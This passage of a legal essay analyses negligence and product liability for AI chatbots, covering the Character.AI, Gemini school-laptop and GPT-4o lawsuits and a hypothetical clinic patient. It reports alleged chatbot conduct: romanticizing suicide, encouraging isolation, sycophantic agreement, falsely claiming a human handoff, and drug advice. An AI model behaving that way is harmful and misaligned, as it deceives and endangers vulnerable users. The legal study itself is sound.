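The duty ruling depends on how one describes the risk. The legal researcher Cecil Abungu (2026) examines this problem in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. In one of Abungu's examples, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family's lawyer would say that anyone could foresee a scheduling system delaying urgent surgery. The developer's lawyer would say that nobody could have foreseen the particular series of computations that put this patient in the wrong place. Both statements may be true, and under current tests the claim fails if the court accepts the developer's description.

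Character.AI's chatbots hold conversations rather than carry out tasks, so Abungu's article does not directly cover them, but the court still had to choose how broadly to describe the risk. The broad description was that young people would become attached to chatbots that seemed human and suffer serious psychological harm, and Google's employees had allegedly warned of something close to this. The risk could also be described narrowly, as one chatbot producing certain sentences for a certain boy, which no one could have predicted. The test in McCain concerns a "generalized" risk, so Florida law gave Conway reason to use the broad description.

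A suit identical to Garcia's could reach a jury in one state and fail in another because the judge finds the harm too unusual. Abungu draws on a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most state courts that consider foreseeability in deciding duty look at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others consider whether the defendant created a class of risk that includes the injury, and only a handful consistently consider the general kind of risk alone. Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped foreseeability from the duty question and leave it to the jury.

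Part of the disagreement goes back to Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad (1928), in which a railroad guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Cardozo held that the railroad owed her no duty because she was outside the foreseeable zone of danger. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that the railroad owed a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability as part of causation. Setzer would have a good case even on Cardozo's view, because the app was rated for ages 12 and over and its maker should have had 14-year-olds like him in mind.

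Abungu proposes that, where foreseeability still matters to duty, courts should accept broad categories of harm as foreseeable. A judge would find it foreseeable that an AI agent may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with its designers' intentions). The developer could still argue to a jury that it took reasonable care or that the particular injury was too remote.

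Abungu's justification is that developers choose to build systems they cannot predict. They could use simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees, but prefer large neural networks because those perform better. Abungu argues that it would be unfair for a developer to escape liability by relying on unpredictability that its own decisions created. Continuing to build on opaque designs despite known risks is also a decision, in Abungu's view, even if opacity is a property of the technology. Abungu adds that developers cannot prove they took reasonable care by showing that the whole industry uses the same methods, because courts do not treat industry custom as proof.

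The argument works well against a developer that claims not to know how its own model behaves. It is less persuasive as a claim that the developer should have chosen a more predictable system, since no decision tree can hold a conversation or answer a patient's open-ended question. For these uses, the only alternative to an unpredictable system was no system. Blaming a developer simply for choosing the unpredictable one comes close to strict liability, although Abungu presents the proposal as a modest change to negligence. The more ordinary justification is that a company has a reason to test its product, limit its uses and watch for trouble when it knows the product will sometimes fail in ways it cannot list in advance.

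The clinic's patient needs the broad description of the harm more than Garcia did. A developer can easily foresee that a model answering questions after surgery will sometimes miss a dangerous symptom, but it would be much harder to foresee that the model would reassure this patient about this swollen calf, particularly if the model had handled similar questions correctly in testing. In a state whose courts ask whether the particular injury was foreseeable, the developer might win before the patient had seen any of its test results.

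But the broad description does not fill the gap in Conway's reasoning about Google, because the danger may have been equally obvious to every company involved in the app.

### The app's design and the chatbots' words

The component theory depends on Character.AI being a product, because section 5 concerns the makers of parts of products. The defendants said the app was a service. Florida's Supreme Court has adopted an older Restatement rule on strict liability that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated software.

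Courts had generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In one case, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its expressive content. But in Brookes v Lyft (2022), a Florida trial court allowed a product claim by a person hit by a Lyft driver whom the company's app had allegedly distracted. The claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it expressed.

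Conway divided Garcia's allegations in the same way. Garcia's objections to sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. She also objected to the app's design, because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its chatbots human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She accepted that the conversations may have been what ultimately harmed Setzer, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

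The missing age check fits this reasoning well, because it would be a defect whatever the chatbots wrote. Human mannerisms are harder to classify, because the typing dots belong to the interface, but stuttering and claims to be a real person are part of the text. Conway's reasoning could also be too broad. Any harmful sentence from a language model is possible only because of how someone designed and trained it, so a plaintiff could redescribe almost any complaint about words as a complaint about design.

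This uncertainty affects Google more than Character Technologies. Garcia claimed that all the defendants had worked together on the app's design, but Conway cited no specific allegation linking Google to the age check or the reporting tools. The defect attributed to Google's component was the model's human-like quality, which is close to the boundary between design and expression. If a later judge had treated that quality as expression, the component theory would have failed. Garcia would then have had to rely on negligence, and Conway had not examined Google's duty separately under that claim.

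### Free speech

The defendants' main argument, which would have ended the case if it had succeeded, was that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output and that users had a right to receive it. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. Courts have let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy its beer, and she thought the company was in a similar position.

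But Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The defendants had compared chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have some constitutional protection. She said they had not explained how chatbots were similar, or why words "strung together by an LLM" (large language model) were speech. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, so she wanted to know whether the chatbots' output was expressive in the same way.

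Conway found guidance in Justice Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v NetChoice (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett thought that an algorithm which removes posts supporting a certain view carries out a human choice about what to publish. She was less sure this was true when a company relies on an AI tool to determine which content is "hateful" and remove it, because a person may not have made the expressive choice. Conway thought that Character.AI's output was closer to the second example.

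Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The free speech group FIRE, in its page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticizes Conway for denying the motion after only a cursory analysis. FIRE's criticism of the reasoning has some merit. Barrett was discussing a company's right to choose what it publishes, while the defendants relied on users' right to read. Once Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, it was not obvious why the absence of a human author should matter so much to a reader.

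Conway did not hold that a chatbot's output is unprotected, however, and a finding that it is speech would not automatically have defeated the claims. The First Amendment did not protect the radio station in Weirum v RKO General, for instance. A company further up the supply chain, such as Google, also has a weaker speech argument of its own. Google could hardly argue both that it had no part in the app and that the app's conversations were its speech, but it could still benefit if the court decided that the users' rights barred every claim.

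### The settlement and Character.AI's bankruptcy

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, as Duffy reports in CNN's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. Families had brought related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the settlement terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

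The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement came before a final judgment that the defendants could have appealed as of right, so neither the component ruling nor the duty ruling was reviewed on such an appeal.

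The settlement also left the facts about Google unresolved. Internal documents and testimony might have shown whether Character Technologies took a model from Google or built a new one from its founders' knowledge, whether Google's engineers worked on the app or Google only rented out machines, and what Google knew about the app's young users. Another plaintiff who sues a model's original developer can cite Conway's order for the legal theory, but will need evidence about the companies in their own case.

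A plaintiff may also need to sue the company behind the model to be paid. Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that investors valued Character Technologies at more than a billion dollars in March 2023, although it had no revenue. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a license to the company's intellectual property.

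In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company says it wants to sell substantially all of its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. If a bankruptcy court approves such a sale, people with claims against the old company generally cannot pursue the buyer and have to seek a share of the proceeds alongside other creditors.

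The clinic's patient could face the same problem if the software company failed, because a claim against that company might be worth very little. Unless the clinic had also been careless, the patient might then receive substantial compensation only if a court decided that the developer owed the patient a duty.

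## Gemini on school laptops: a model supplied through an intermediary

In Garcia, the intermediary between Google and the boy who died was another company's app. In a suit filed in California in November 2026, the intermediary is a school, and Google made nearly everything else involved. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, allege that months of conversations with the AI in Google Search, on a school-issued laptop, brought her close to suicide. She survived. No judge has ruled on the claims, so most of the detail about Google's conduct comes from the family's complaint.

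### The suit

The parents, who call themselves John and Jane Doe and their daughter Emma, are suing Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) lists eight claims. Two are for strict liability, over defective design and failure to warn. Three are for negligence, over the design, the lack of warnings and Google's general conduct. The rest are for fraudulent concealment, negligent infliction of emotional distress and breach of California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect after Emma's heavy use had begun.

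Google supplies its education products to schools. Emma's school gave her a Chromebook running Google's software, and she had to use it for schoolwork. Her parents say they did not know it gave her access to Gemini, Google's AI model. They had no agreement with Google about it, and if Emma clicked through any terms when she first signed in, she could probably cancel them because she is a minor.

The school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, according to The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026). But Google Search stayed available, including AI Mode, a feature that answers questions in a running conversation. Emma began using it heavily in December 2025, the month Google released a new model, Gemini 3 Flash. By March she was sending and receiving thousands of messages a month. Monitoring software the school had bought from another company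 then flagged a document she was writing, and her parents stepped in.

The complaint cites tests by KORA, a non-profit research group, in which Gemini 3 Flash handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately 7 percent of the time and scored a third lower on safety than its predecessor. If those figures are accurate, they are strong evidence that the model was unsafe for children. Whether Google was careless in December also depends on what its own tests had found by then, or would have found if it had run them.

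Google told reporters that it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously. It also argues that AI Mode has safeguards against conversations about self-harm and against attempts to get around them. One of the family's lawyers replied that Emma "was able to keep going back". As of early December, press coverage had not mentioned a formal answer from Google in court.

Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case moved from state court to a federal court in California in November. The family may ask the federal judge to send it back, because Google is based in California. A company generally cannot move a case out of its home state's courts once the plaintiff has formally served it, if the only basis for federal jurisdiction is that the parties come from different states.

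Either court will have to choose between the law of California, where Google is based, and that of North Carolina, where Emma lives. A North Carolina statute rules out strict liability in product cases, so under its law the family would depend mainly on negligence, and whether AI Mode is a product would matter much less. North Carolina also keeps contributory negligence, under which a careless plaintiff recovers nothing. State law presumes that a child of Emma's age cannot be contributorily negligent, but a defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

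Google may also raise Section 230 as a defense. In July a federal judge seemed ready to dismiss a different suit on that ground, according to *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools* (Dinzeo, 2026). That suit accused Google of exposing children to harmful content through school Chromebooks and education tools. The defense fits Emma's case less well because Gemini wrote the replies she complains of. Google would have a better argument about any reply that mostly repeated a web page.

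### What the school could control

Google's most useful defense may be that looking after students was the school's job. Parents from eight states filed a separate class action in Texas on 1 December, seeking an order to remove Gemini from Google's education products but no damages. Google responded that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms", according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

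Emma's family alleges that the school did not have that control. A *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026) found that administrators could switch the Gemini app on or off but had complained that they could not disable AI Mode or AI Overview, the summaries above search results. If that was true when Emma was using the laptop, the school had blocked every chatbot it could, and Google had left one running inside a tool that students needed for homework.

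Some evidence points against this. The Los Angeles school district disabled AI Mode on student devices at the start of the school year that began in 2026, and later disabled AI Overview too. But it did so months after Emma's crisis, and a smaller district may lack the technical staff to do the same. The parties will probably need testimony from Google's engineers and the school's administrators about which settings existed between December and March.

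*Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google changed its policy so that Search, Gemini and some related tools would stay off for students until administrators turned them on. Schools that turn on Search still have to accept its AI features, according to *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (Claims Journal, 2026). Federal evidence rules bar the family from using this change to prove that Google had been careless, but they could use it to show that Google was able to switch the features off, if Google denies it. The new policy also gives Google a better defense in future cases because schools will have made an explicit choice, although it is a fairly poor choice when they must accept AI to get Search.

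In a state that divides fault, the school's conduct could reduce what Google has to pay. The family's lawyers say in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that the monitoring software was misconfigured and sent its alert to a counselor who had left the school nine months earlier. They also say that Google lets ordinary account holders see full records of their conversations with its AI but withholds those records for student accounts, so neither the school nor the parents could have read them. If Google withheld records the school needed to supervise students, it can hardly blame the school for poor supervision. The family did not sue the school board. Recovering money from the board would be hard anyway, because North Carolina generally protects school boards from negligence claims unless they have bought insurance that covers such claims.

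### Warning the buyer instead of the user

Since MacPherson, a supplier can no longer defeat a negligence claim simply by showing that it had no contract with the injured person. But it can sometimes show that it took reasonable care by informing its customer and leaving the customer to protect everyone else. American courts have several overlapping rules about when informing the customer is enough.

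The usual starting point is section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), which covers anyone who supplies an article for others to use, including by lending it or giving it away. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it knows or has reason to know that the article is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, has no reason to believe that the users will realize this, and fails to take reasonable care to inform them. Under an official comment, informing an intermediary is sometimes enough, depending on how serious the danger is, how far the supplier can trust the intermediary to pass on the information, and how hard it would be to warn the users directly.

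In Goodbar v Whitehead Brothers (1984), a federal judge ruled for the suppliers on this ground. Workers at a foundry in Lynchburg, Virginia, had developed silicosis, a lung disease, from breathing sand dust, and sued the companies that sold the foundry its sand. The foundry had known about silicosis for decades and controlled the working conditions. The suppliers delivered sand by the truckload and railcar, so they had no bags to print warnings on, and they had no practical way to identify and train a changing workforce in someone else's factory.

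Lawyers call this the knowledgeable purchaser defense when they emphasize what the foundry knew, and the bulk supplier defense when they emphasize the lack of packaging and the buyer's repackaging or processing of the material. A bulk supplier normally has to show that its buyer knew of the danger or that it adequately warned the buyer, and that the buyer was able to warn the people who would be exposed.

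California's version is the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, which its supreme court adopted in Webb v Special Electric (2016). Special Electric had supplied crocidolite, an especially dangerous type of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which put it into pipes. William Webb handled the pipes while working for a company that sold them, and decades later developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn if it adequately warns its buyer, or if it knows that the buyer is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn people downstream, and it must prove all this.

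Special Electric lost. Johns-Manville, one of the largest asbestos companies in the world, certainly knew that asbestos was dangerous, but the evidence did not establish that it knew about the particular risk of crocidolite. There was also evidence that a Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer than other types of asbestos, and no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

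The decision is a problem for a developer whose only warning is that its model can make mistakes. Every software company already knows that, just as Johns-Manville knew that asbestos in general was dangerous. In the clinic example, the specific danger is that the model tends to reassure people who describe the symptoms of a blood clot. The developer may be the only company that has tested for this, and if it kept the results to itself, it cannot easily argue that the software company should have known about the danger.

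The learned intermediary doctrine applies to prescription drugs and many medical devices. The manufacturer has to warn the doctor, who knows the patient and decides whether the treatment is suitable. A patient who was not warned can sue the manufacturer only if its warning to the doctor was inadequate. The doctrine depends on a doctor making a decision about the individual patient. In Davis v Wyeth Laboratories (1968), a Montana man caught polio from an oral vaccine he took at a mass immunization clinic. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor there was weighing each person's risk.

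The app that answered the clinic's patient is more like the immunization clinic than a consultation, because no doctor saw the question about the swollen calf before the reply appeared. If the surgeon had typed the question and decided what to tell the patient, the developer would have a much stronger argument and could cite Sampson v HeartWise, where the license left diagnosis to the clinic. The doctrine barely applies in Emma's case, since no teacher decided whether AI Mode was suitable for her in particular.

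### A model that the developer still runs

These rules all help a supplier defend against a claim that it should have warned someone, but they help much less against a claim that it made the product carelessly. Buick would not have escaped liability by telling Close Brothers that its wheels were sometimes rotten. A patient who alleges that the developer trained or tested its model badly can therefore concede that the software company received every warning and still have a case. Emma's lawyers pleaded negligent design separately from negligent failure to warn, so the design claim could survive if the warning claim fails.

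The rules also assume that the supplier loses contact with the article. The sand companies could not reach the foundry's workers, but a developer that hosts a model can add a warning to the model's answers, refuse some questions, or direct a person in danger to human help. These measures cost a tiny fraction of what a sand company would have to spend to train foundry workers. This weakens the best reason for letting a supplier rely on its customer. It also makes Google's position harder to defend, because Google controlled both the model and the search page through which Emma used it.

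In a letter asking Google to stop offering Gemini to children under 13, campaign groups led by EPIC (2025) wrote that the companies making such complex systems "best understand their products" and are best placed to make them safe. The letter is advocacy, but the point has a basis in section 388, which makes the supplier's superior knowledge a condition of liability.

The deployer may also be unable to check the model it has bought. A software company can test many questions, but patients will phrase some of theirs differently, and the developer may replace the model the following month. A small clinic could hardly test the model at all. A school that cannot read its students' conversations with an AI cannot tell whether the safeguards are failing.

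Developers can answer some of this. The software company knows that its users have just had operations, writes the model's instructions, and can hire doctors to test the finished app. The developer may know nothing about the users, the instructions or any such testing. Healthcare customers often want the developer not to store patients' conversations, and a developer that has promised not to look at them cannot fairly be blamed for failing to notice what they contained. It would still have to explain how it tested the model before release and how it handled complaints.

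Och, in *Negligence & AI*, a lawyer's overview of these suits, expects defendants to try to shift liability upstream or downstream by arguing that they lacked control or a direct relationship with the plaintiff. Och also warns companies that plaintiffs may treat ambitious public statements about safety as evidence of the standard the company should have met. Plaintiffs could use Google's statement that schools have control in this way. If schools could not turn off AI Mode when Emma was using it, the statement describes a precaution that Google apparently thought sensible but had not provided.

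### What the contracts can do

A contract between a developer and a deployer can determine which of them ultimately pays. If the clinic's patient wins $1 million and the jury puts 40 percent of the fault on the developer, the developer could ask the software company to cover its $400,000 share under terms like OpenAI's. Under terms like Anthropic's, the developer could do so only if the claim arose from the customer's input data or from a use that broke Anthropic's rules.

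Those rules might well cover this app. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reaches a consumer. If the software company let the model answer patients without that review, Anthropic could demand reimbursement. Anthropic could also use the rule to argue that it took reasonable care, because a nurse who read the reply might have noticed the danger. That argument would be weaker if Anthropic knew that the app was answering patients within seconds, at any hour, and did nothing.

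The developer may still not recover its losses. Courts often refuse to read an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, as covering losses caused by the protected party's own negligence unless the wording is clear. The cap on liability could also limit recovery if it applies to the indemnity, since a small software company might have paid only $30,000 in fees over the previous year. An indemnity from a bankrupt company is nearly worthless. Many states also restrict the power of public bodies, including public schools, to promise an indemnity at all.

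Contracts more directly affect a person who subscribes to the developer's own service. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 require arbitration, a private procedure without a jury, for most disputes in the United States unless the user opts out within 30 days. They also cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid over the previous year. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 for a serious injury if the cap were enforced.

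A waiver of negligence claims in a chatbot's terms might not hold. In Tunkl v Regents (1963), a Los Angeles hospital had made a patient sign away any claim for negligence before it would admit him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release because the hospital provided an essential public service and patients had no power to bargain. A chatbot subscription is less essential than a hospital bed, so a developer would have some chance of persuading a court that Tunkl does not apply. Arbitration clauses are harder to escape because federal law strongly favors them, although the user can still bring the injury claim before the arbitrator.

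A contract between Google and a school district ordinarily cannot determine what Google owes a child who never agreed to it, because the duty comes from the law and the claim belongs to the injured child.

The position is less clear when the patient has accepted someone else's terms. The app's sign-up page might limit the liability of the software company "and its suppliers", and the developer would claim to be one of those suppliers. In Herd v Krawill Machinery (1959), a dockside contractor dropped a press while loading it onto a ship. The shipping contract limited the carrier's liability to $500 a package, and the contractor wanted the same protection. The US Supreme Court refused because the contract did not clearly extend the limit to anyone but the carrier. Lawyers then wrote contracts that explicitly covered contractors, and courts have often enforced those between businesses. A patient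 who tapped "agree" has a better argument for escaping such a clause than a business would, especially in a state that follows Tunkl.

Consent is different from a limit on liability. In a 2025 privacy suit over data from Chromebooks, Google argued that it did not need parents' consent because it had the schools' consent, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). The EdTech Law Center, which now represents Emma, disputes the idea that schools legally stand in for parents in a white paper republished as NEPC's *Three Lies About EdTech and the Law*. Even if Google is right, a school that lets a company collect a child's data has not agreed that the company may be careless with the child's health.

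### The clinic's patient, three ways

The strength of the patient's claim depends a good deal on what happened to the model between the developer and the app. In each version, the app gives the same reply about the swollen calf and the patient suffers the same injury.

**The developer hosts the model and the software company uses it unchanged.** The software company has added only instructions to answer questions after surgery in a friendly way. This is the patient's strongest case for a duty. The injury is physical, the developer sells access to healthcare businesses and can foresee patients, and the reply came from a model it trained and was still running. The "without new tests" condition in MacPherson gives the developer little help if it knew its customers could try only a small sample of questions. Under the component supplier rule, a defect in the model that caused the harm would be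 enough, whether or not the developer helped design the app.

The developer would do better to contest breach, since owing a duty of care does not make it responsible for every bad answer. If it tested the model on thousands of medical questions, published the error rate, told customers not to rely on the model for urgent symptoms and offered a filter that sends such questions to a nurse, a jury could easily find that the developer was careful and the software company was not.

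The software company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case 5,000 old messages between nurses and patients. Most of the messages are reassuring because most patients were recovering normally. After this training, the model is kinder and more likely to say that swelling is normal.

The patient first needs to find out which company introduced the fault. An expert could ask the original model the same question many times. If it also misses the clot, the developer's carelessness may have contributed to the injury whatever the software company did later. If the original model's answers recommend going to hospital and only the fine-tuned model's answers are reassuring, the developer can argue that the software company substantially modified the model and became responsible for it. Choi thinks the developer's argument that the harm was unforeseeable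 is also strongest in this situation.

Two decisions of New York's highest court suggest how a court might approach this. In Robinson v Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. The court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the machine was safe when it left the factory. But in Liriano v Hobart (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a 17-year-old worker lost his hand. Hobart had learned that many customers were removing the guard. The court held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about modifications it should foresee, even if it is not liable for the design.

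By analogy, the developer would probably owe a duty to warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers had shown by 2023 that this can happen even when the training examples are harmless, so a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The argument for a duty is therefore moderately strong, and stronger if the developer hosts the fine-tuned version and could have run its usual safety tests on it. If the software company had that warning and skipped its own tests, it should bear most of the blame.

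The software company runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The model's developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. The developer does not know that the software company exists, receives no fees, sees no conversations and cannot correct the copy that the clinic's patients use.

This is the patient's weakest case for a duty, although it most resembles MacPherson's. The developer made something, released it and lost control of it, much as Buick did with the car. Section 388 covers people who give things away as well as sellers, so the claim does not fail just because the developer charged nothing. But a court is more likely to accept that a developer owes no duty to distant victims when the developer has no relationship with the business that reached them. The software company had a fixed copy, could test it for as long as it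 liked and could decide not to use it for medicine. If the developer's documentation warned against medical use, the developer would have a strong argument that the software company's decision to ignore the warning was the real cause of the injury.

The patient would have a better chance if the developer had advertised the open model for healthcare, or had known of a dangerous fault and released the model without disclosing it. Choi worries that product law encourages AI companies to release their models to the public and disclaim responsibility for what follows, because it treats a product as final on release. In negligence, a plaintiff can at least challenge the decision to release the model.

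The open-weight patient does have one practical advantage. An expert can download the same model and test it, whereas a hosted model may have changed since the patient used it. Och notes that updates and version changes can make it harder to identify which system caused an injury. A patient harmed by a hosted model would need the developer to produce the old version or records of it, which would probably take a court order.

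### If the patient loses only money

Suppose instead that the patient asks whether their insurance covers a follow-up scan. The app says yes, the patient has the scan, and the insurer refuses to pay the $2,400 bill. Because the loss is only financial, the economic loss limit defeats most negligence claims against the developer, even if the developer hosts the model and tested it carelessly.

California allows some exceptions to the limit where the parties have a special relationship, which depends partly on whether the defendant's transaction was meant to affect the plaintiff. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the state's supreme court refused to extend the exception to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The patient has some argument against the software company, because its contract with the clinic was plainly meant to affect patients.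 The argument against the developer is weaker, because it offers its standard terms to every kind of business.

The clinic is the better defendant because it has a contract with the patient and chose to answer billing questions through the app. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which compensates some people who lose money by relying on careless statements. The decision does not bind American courts, and the tribunal decided only the claim against the airline, which had dealt with the passenger.

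## The GPT-4o lawsuits: software that changed after people began using it

OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in May 2024. It changed the model repeatedly while people were using it, and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users and bereaved families blame GPT-4o for suicides, delusions, a fatal overdose and a killing, and many of them have sued OpenAI in California. Most of the people harmed used ChatGPT directly, rather than through a dealer or clinic. But courts judge a product by its condition when the maker sold it, and it is hard to say when OpenAI sold a user the version that answered them. The clinic's patient would face this difficulty too, in addition to having no contract.

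### The California proceeding

California lets one judge handle similar suits from different counties. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined 12 suits against OpenAI into the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move. Two plaintiffs opposed it: Matthew Raine, whose son had died, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. The plaintiffs' co-lead counsel later counted 19 suits (Lanier Law Firm, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more from October 2026 that will probably join them.

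Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the chatbot had not caused his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also pointed to his messages about having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. The referrals are good evidence that OpenAI's safeguards worked to some extent. They also help his parents, because each time the system had detected danger and could have ended the conversation.

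Zane Shamblin, 23, started using ChatGPT for help with homework. His parents allege that the harm began with the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' summary, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They say the chatbot encouraged him to withdraw from other people and romanticized suicide during a four-hour conversation just before he died. They also allege that it displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. They are suing in strict liability and negligence over the design and the lack of warnings.

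OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees that it is a service, the strict liability claims will probably fail, as they did in Judge Kuhl's social media ruling, and the plaintiffs will depend on negligence.

Murphy's order halted challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. Edelson (2026), a firm that represents people suing OpenAI, wrote in May that courts were still working through the threshold legal questions. No court appears to have decided since then whether OpenAI owed these plaintiffs a duty of care, or whether GPT-4o was defective. The accounts of what the chatbot wrote are still allegations.

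### One name for many models

OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for a series of models. The original came out on 13 May 2024 and became ChatGPT's default. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide, lists later updates, including one in November 2024 that OpenAI advertised as more natural and tailored, and another in January 2025. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI introduced a version so eager to agree with users that the company began restoring the previous one on 28 April. More updates followed until July. On 7 August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but it brought the old model back for paying customers within days because many of them missed it. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

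That May, OpenAI published an explanation of the April failure. Some of its expert testers had felt that the new version behaved slightly oddly, but the company released it because automated tests and trials with users had gone well. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

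The dates limit how plaintiffs can use the April update. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before it, so it cannot have harmed him. Alice Carrier and Shamblin died in July, and another user killed his mother and himself on 5 August. By then OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the danger, which is strong evidence of what it knew. But it had also withdrawn the April version, so these plaintiffs have to show what was wrong with earlier or later versions.

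### Complaints that blame a new version

Alice Carrier was a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. She began using ChatGPT in November 2023, when it ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. In March 2024 she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT encouraged her to call a helpline, consider therapy and talk to someone she trusted. Her mother alleges that OpenAI's updates made the replies dangerous. By June 2025 GPT-4o was allegedly offering to be the person who sat with Alice in the darkness, and agreeing with her when she did not want to call a crisis line.

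The dates in the complaint do not fully support this account. GPT-4o became Alice's default model in May 2024, but the lawyers accept that its replies stayed appropriate for the rest of that year. They also accept that in January 2025, when she wrote about wanting to cut herself, it appropriately encouraged her to seek human contact. If an update was at fault, it was probably a later one, and the allegation that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week before the May 2024 launch does little to explain that. The lawyers' example of the more servile tone they connect with the April update is from 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing it. A breakup and strained relationships also led Alice to have longer and more personal conversations with GPT-4o, and an expert would have to separate the effect of those conversations from that of the updates.

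The parents of a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, compare versions more directly. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*, reports that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drug use. The parents allege that GPT-4o gave their son more direct guidance and drew on his history of drug use. They also allege that on his last day it suggested Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a plant-based drug, and did not direct him to medical help. If an older version refused only some of these questions, OpenAI can argue that their son would have received an answer from it by asking again.

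The Raines allege in their amended complaint that OpenAI changed its written rules for its models in May 2024, telling them to continue conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them, and relaxed the rules again in February 2025, two months before Adam died. If internal documents confirm this, the Raines will have two dated decisions by identifiable people, which are easier to present to a jury than a gradual change in tone.

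Comparing versions could also help plaintiffs show a reasonable alternative design, the hardest part of a design claim. According to the National Law Review's article, this requirement fits language models badly because nobody programs their individual answers. An older version is an alternative design that millions of people have already used. OpenAI could reply that GPT-3.5 was worse at almost everything else, but that reply would be much weaker if plaintiffs compared two consecutive updates of GPT-4o.

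### The condition of a product when sold

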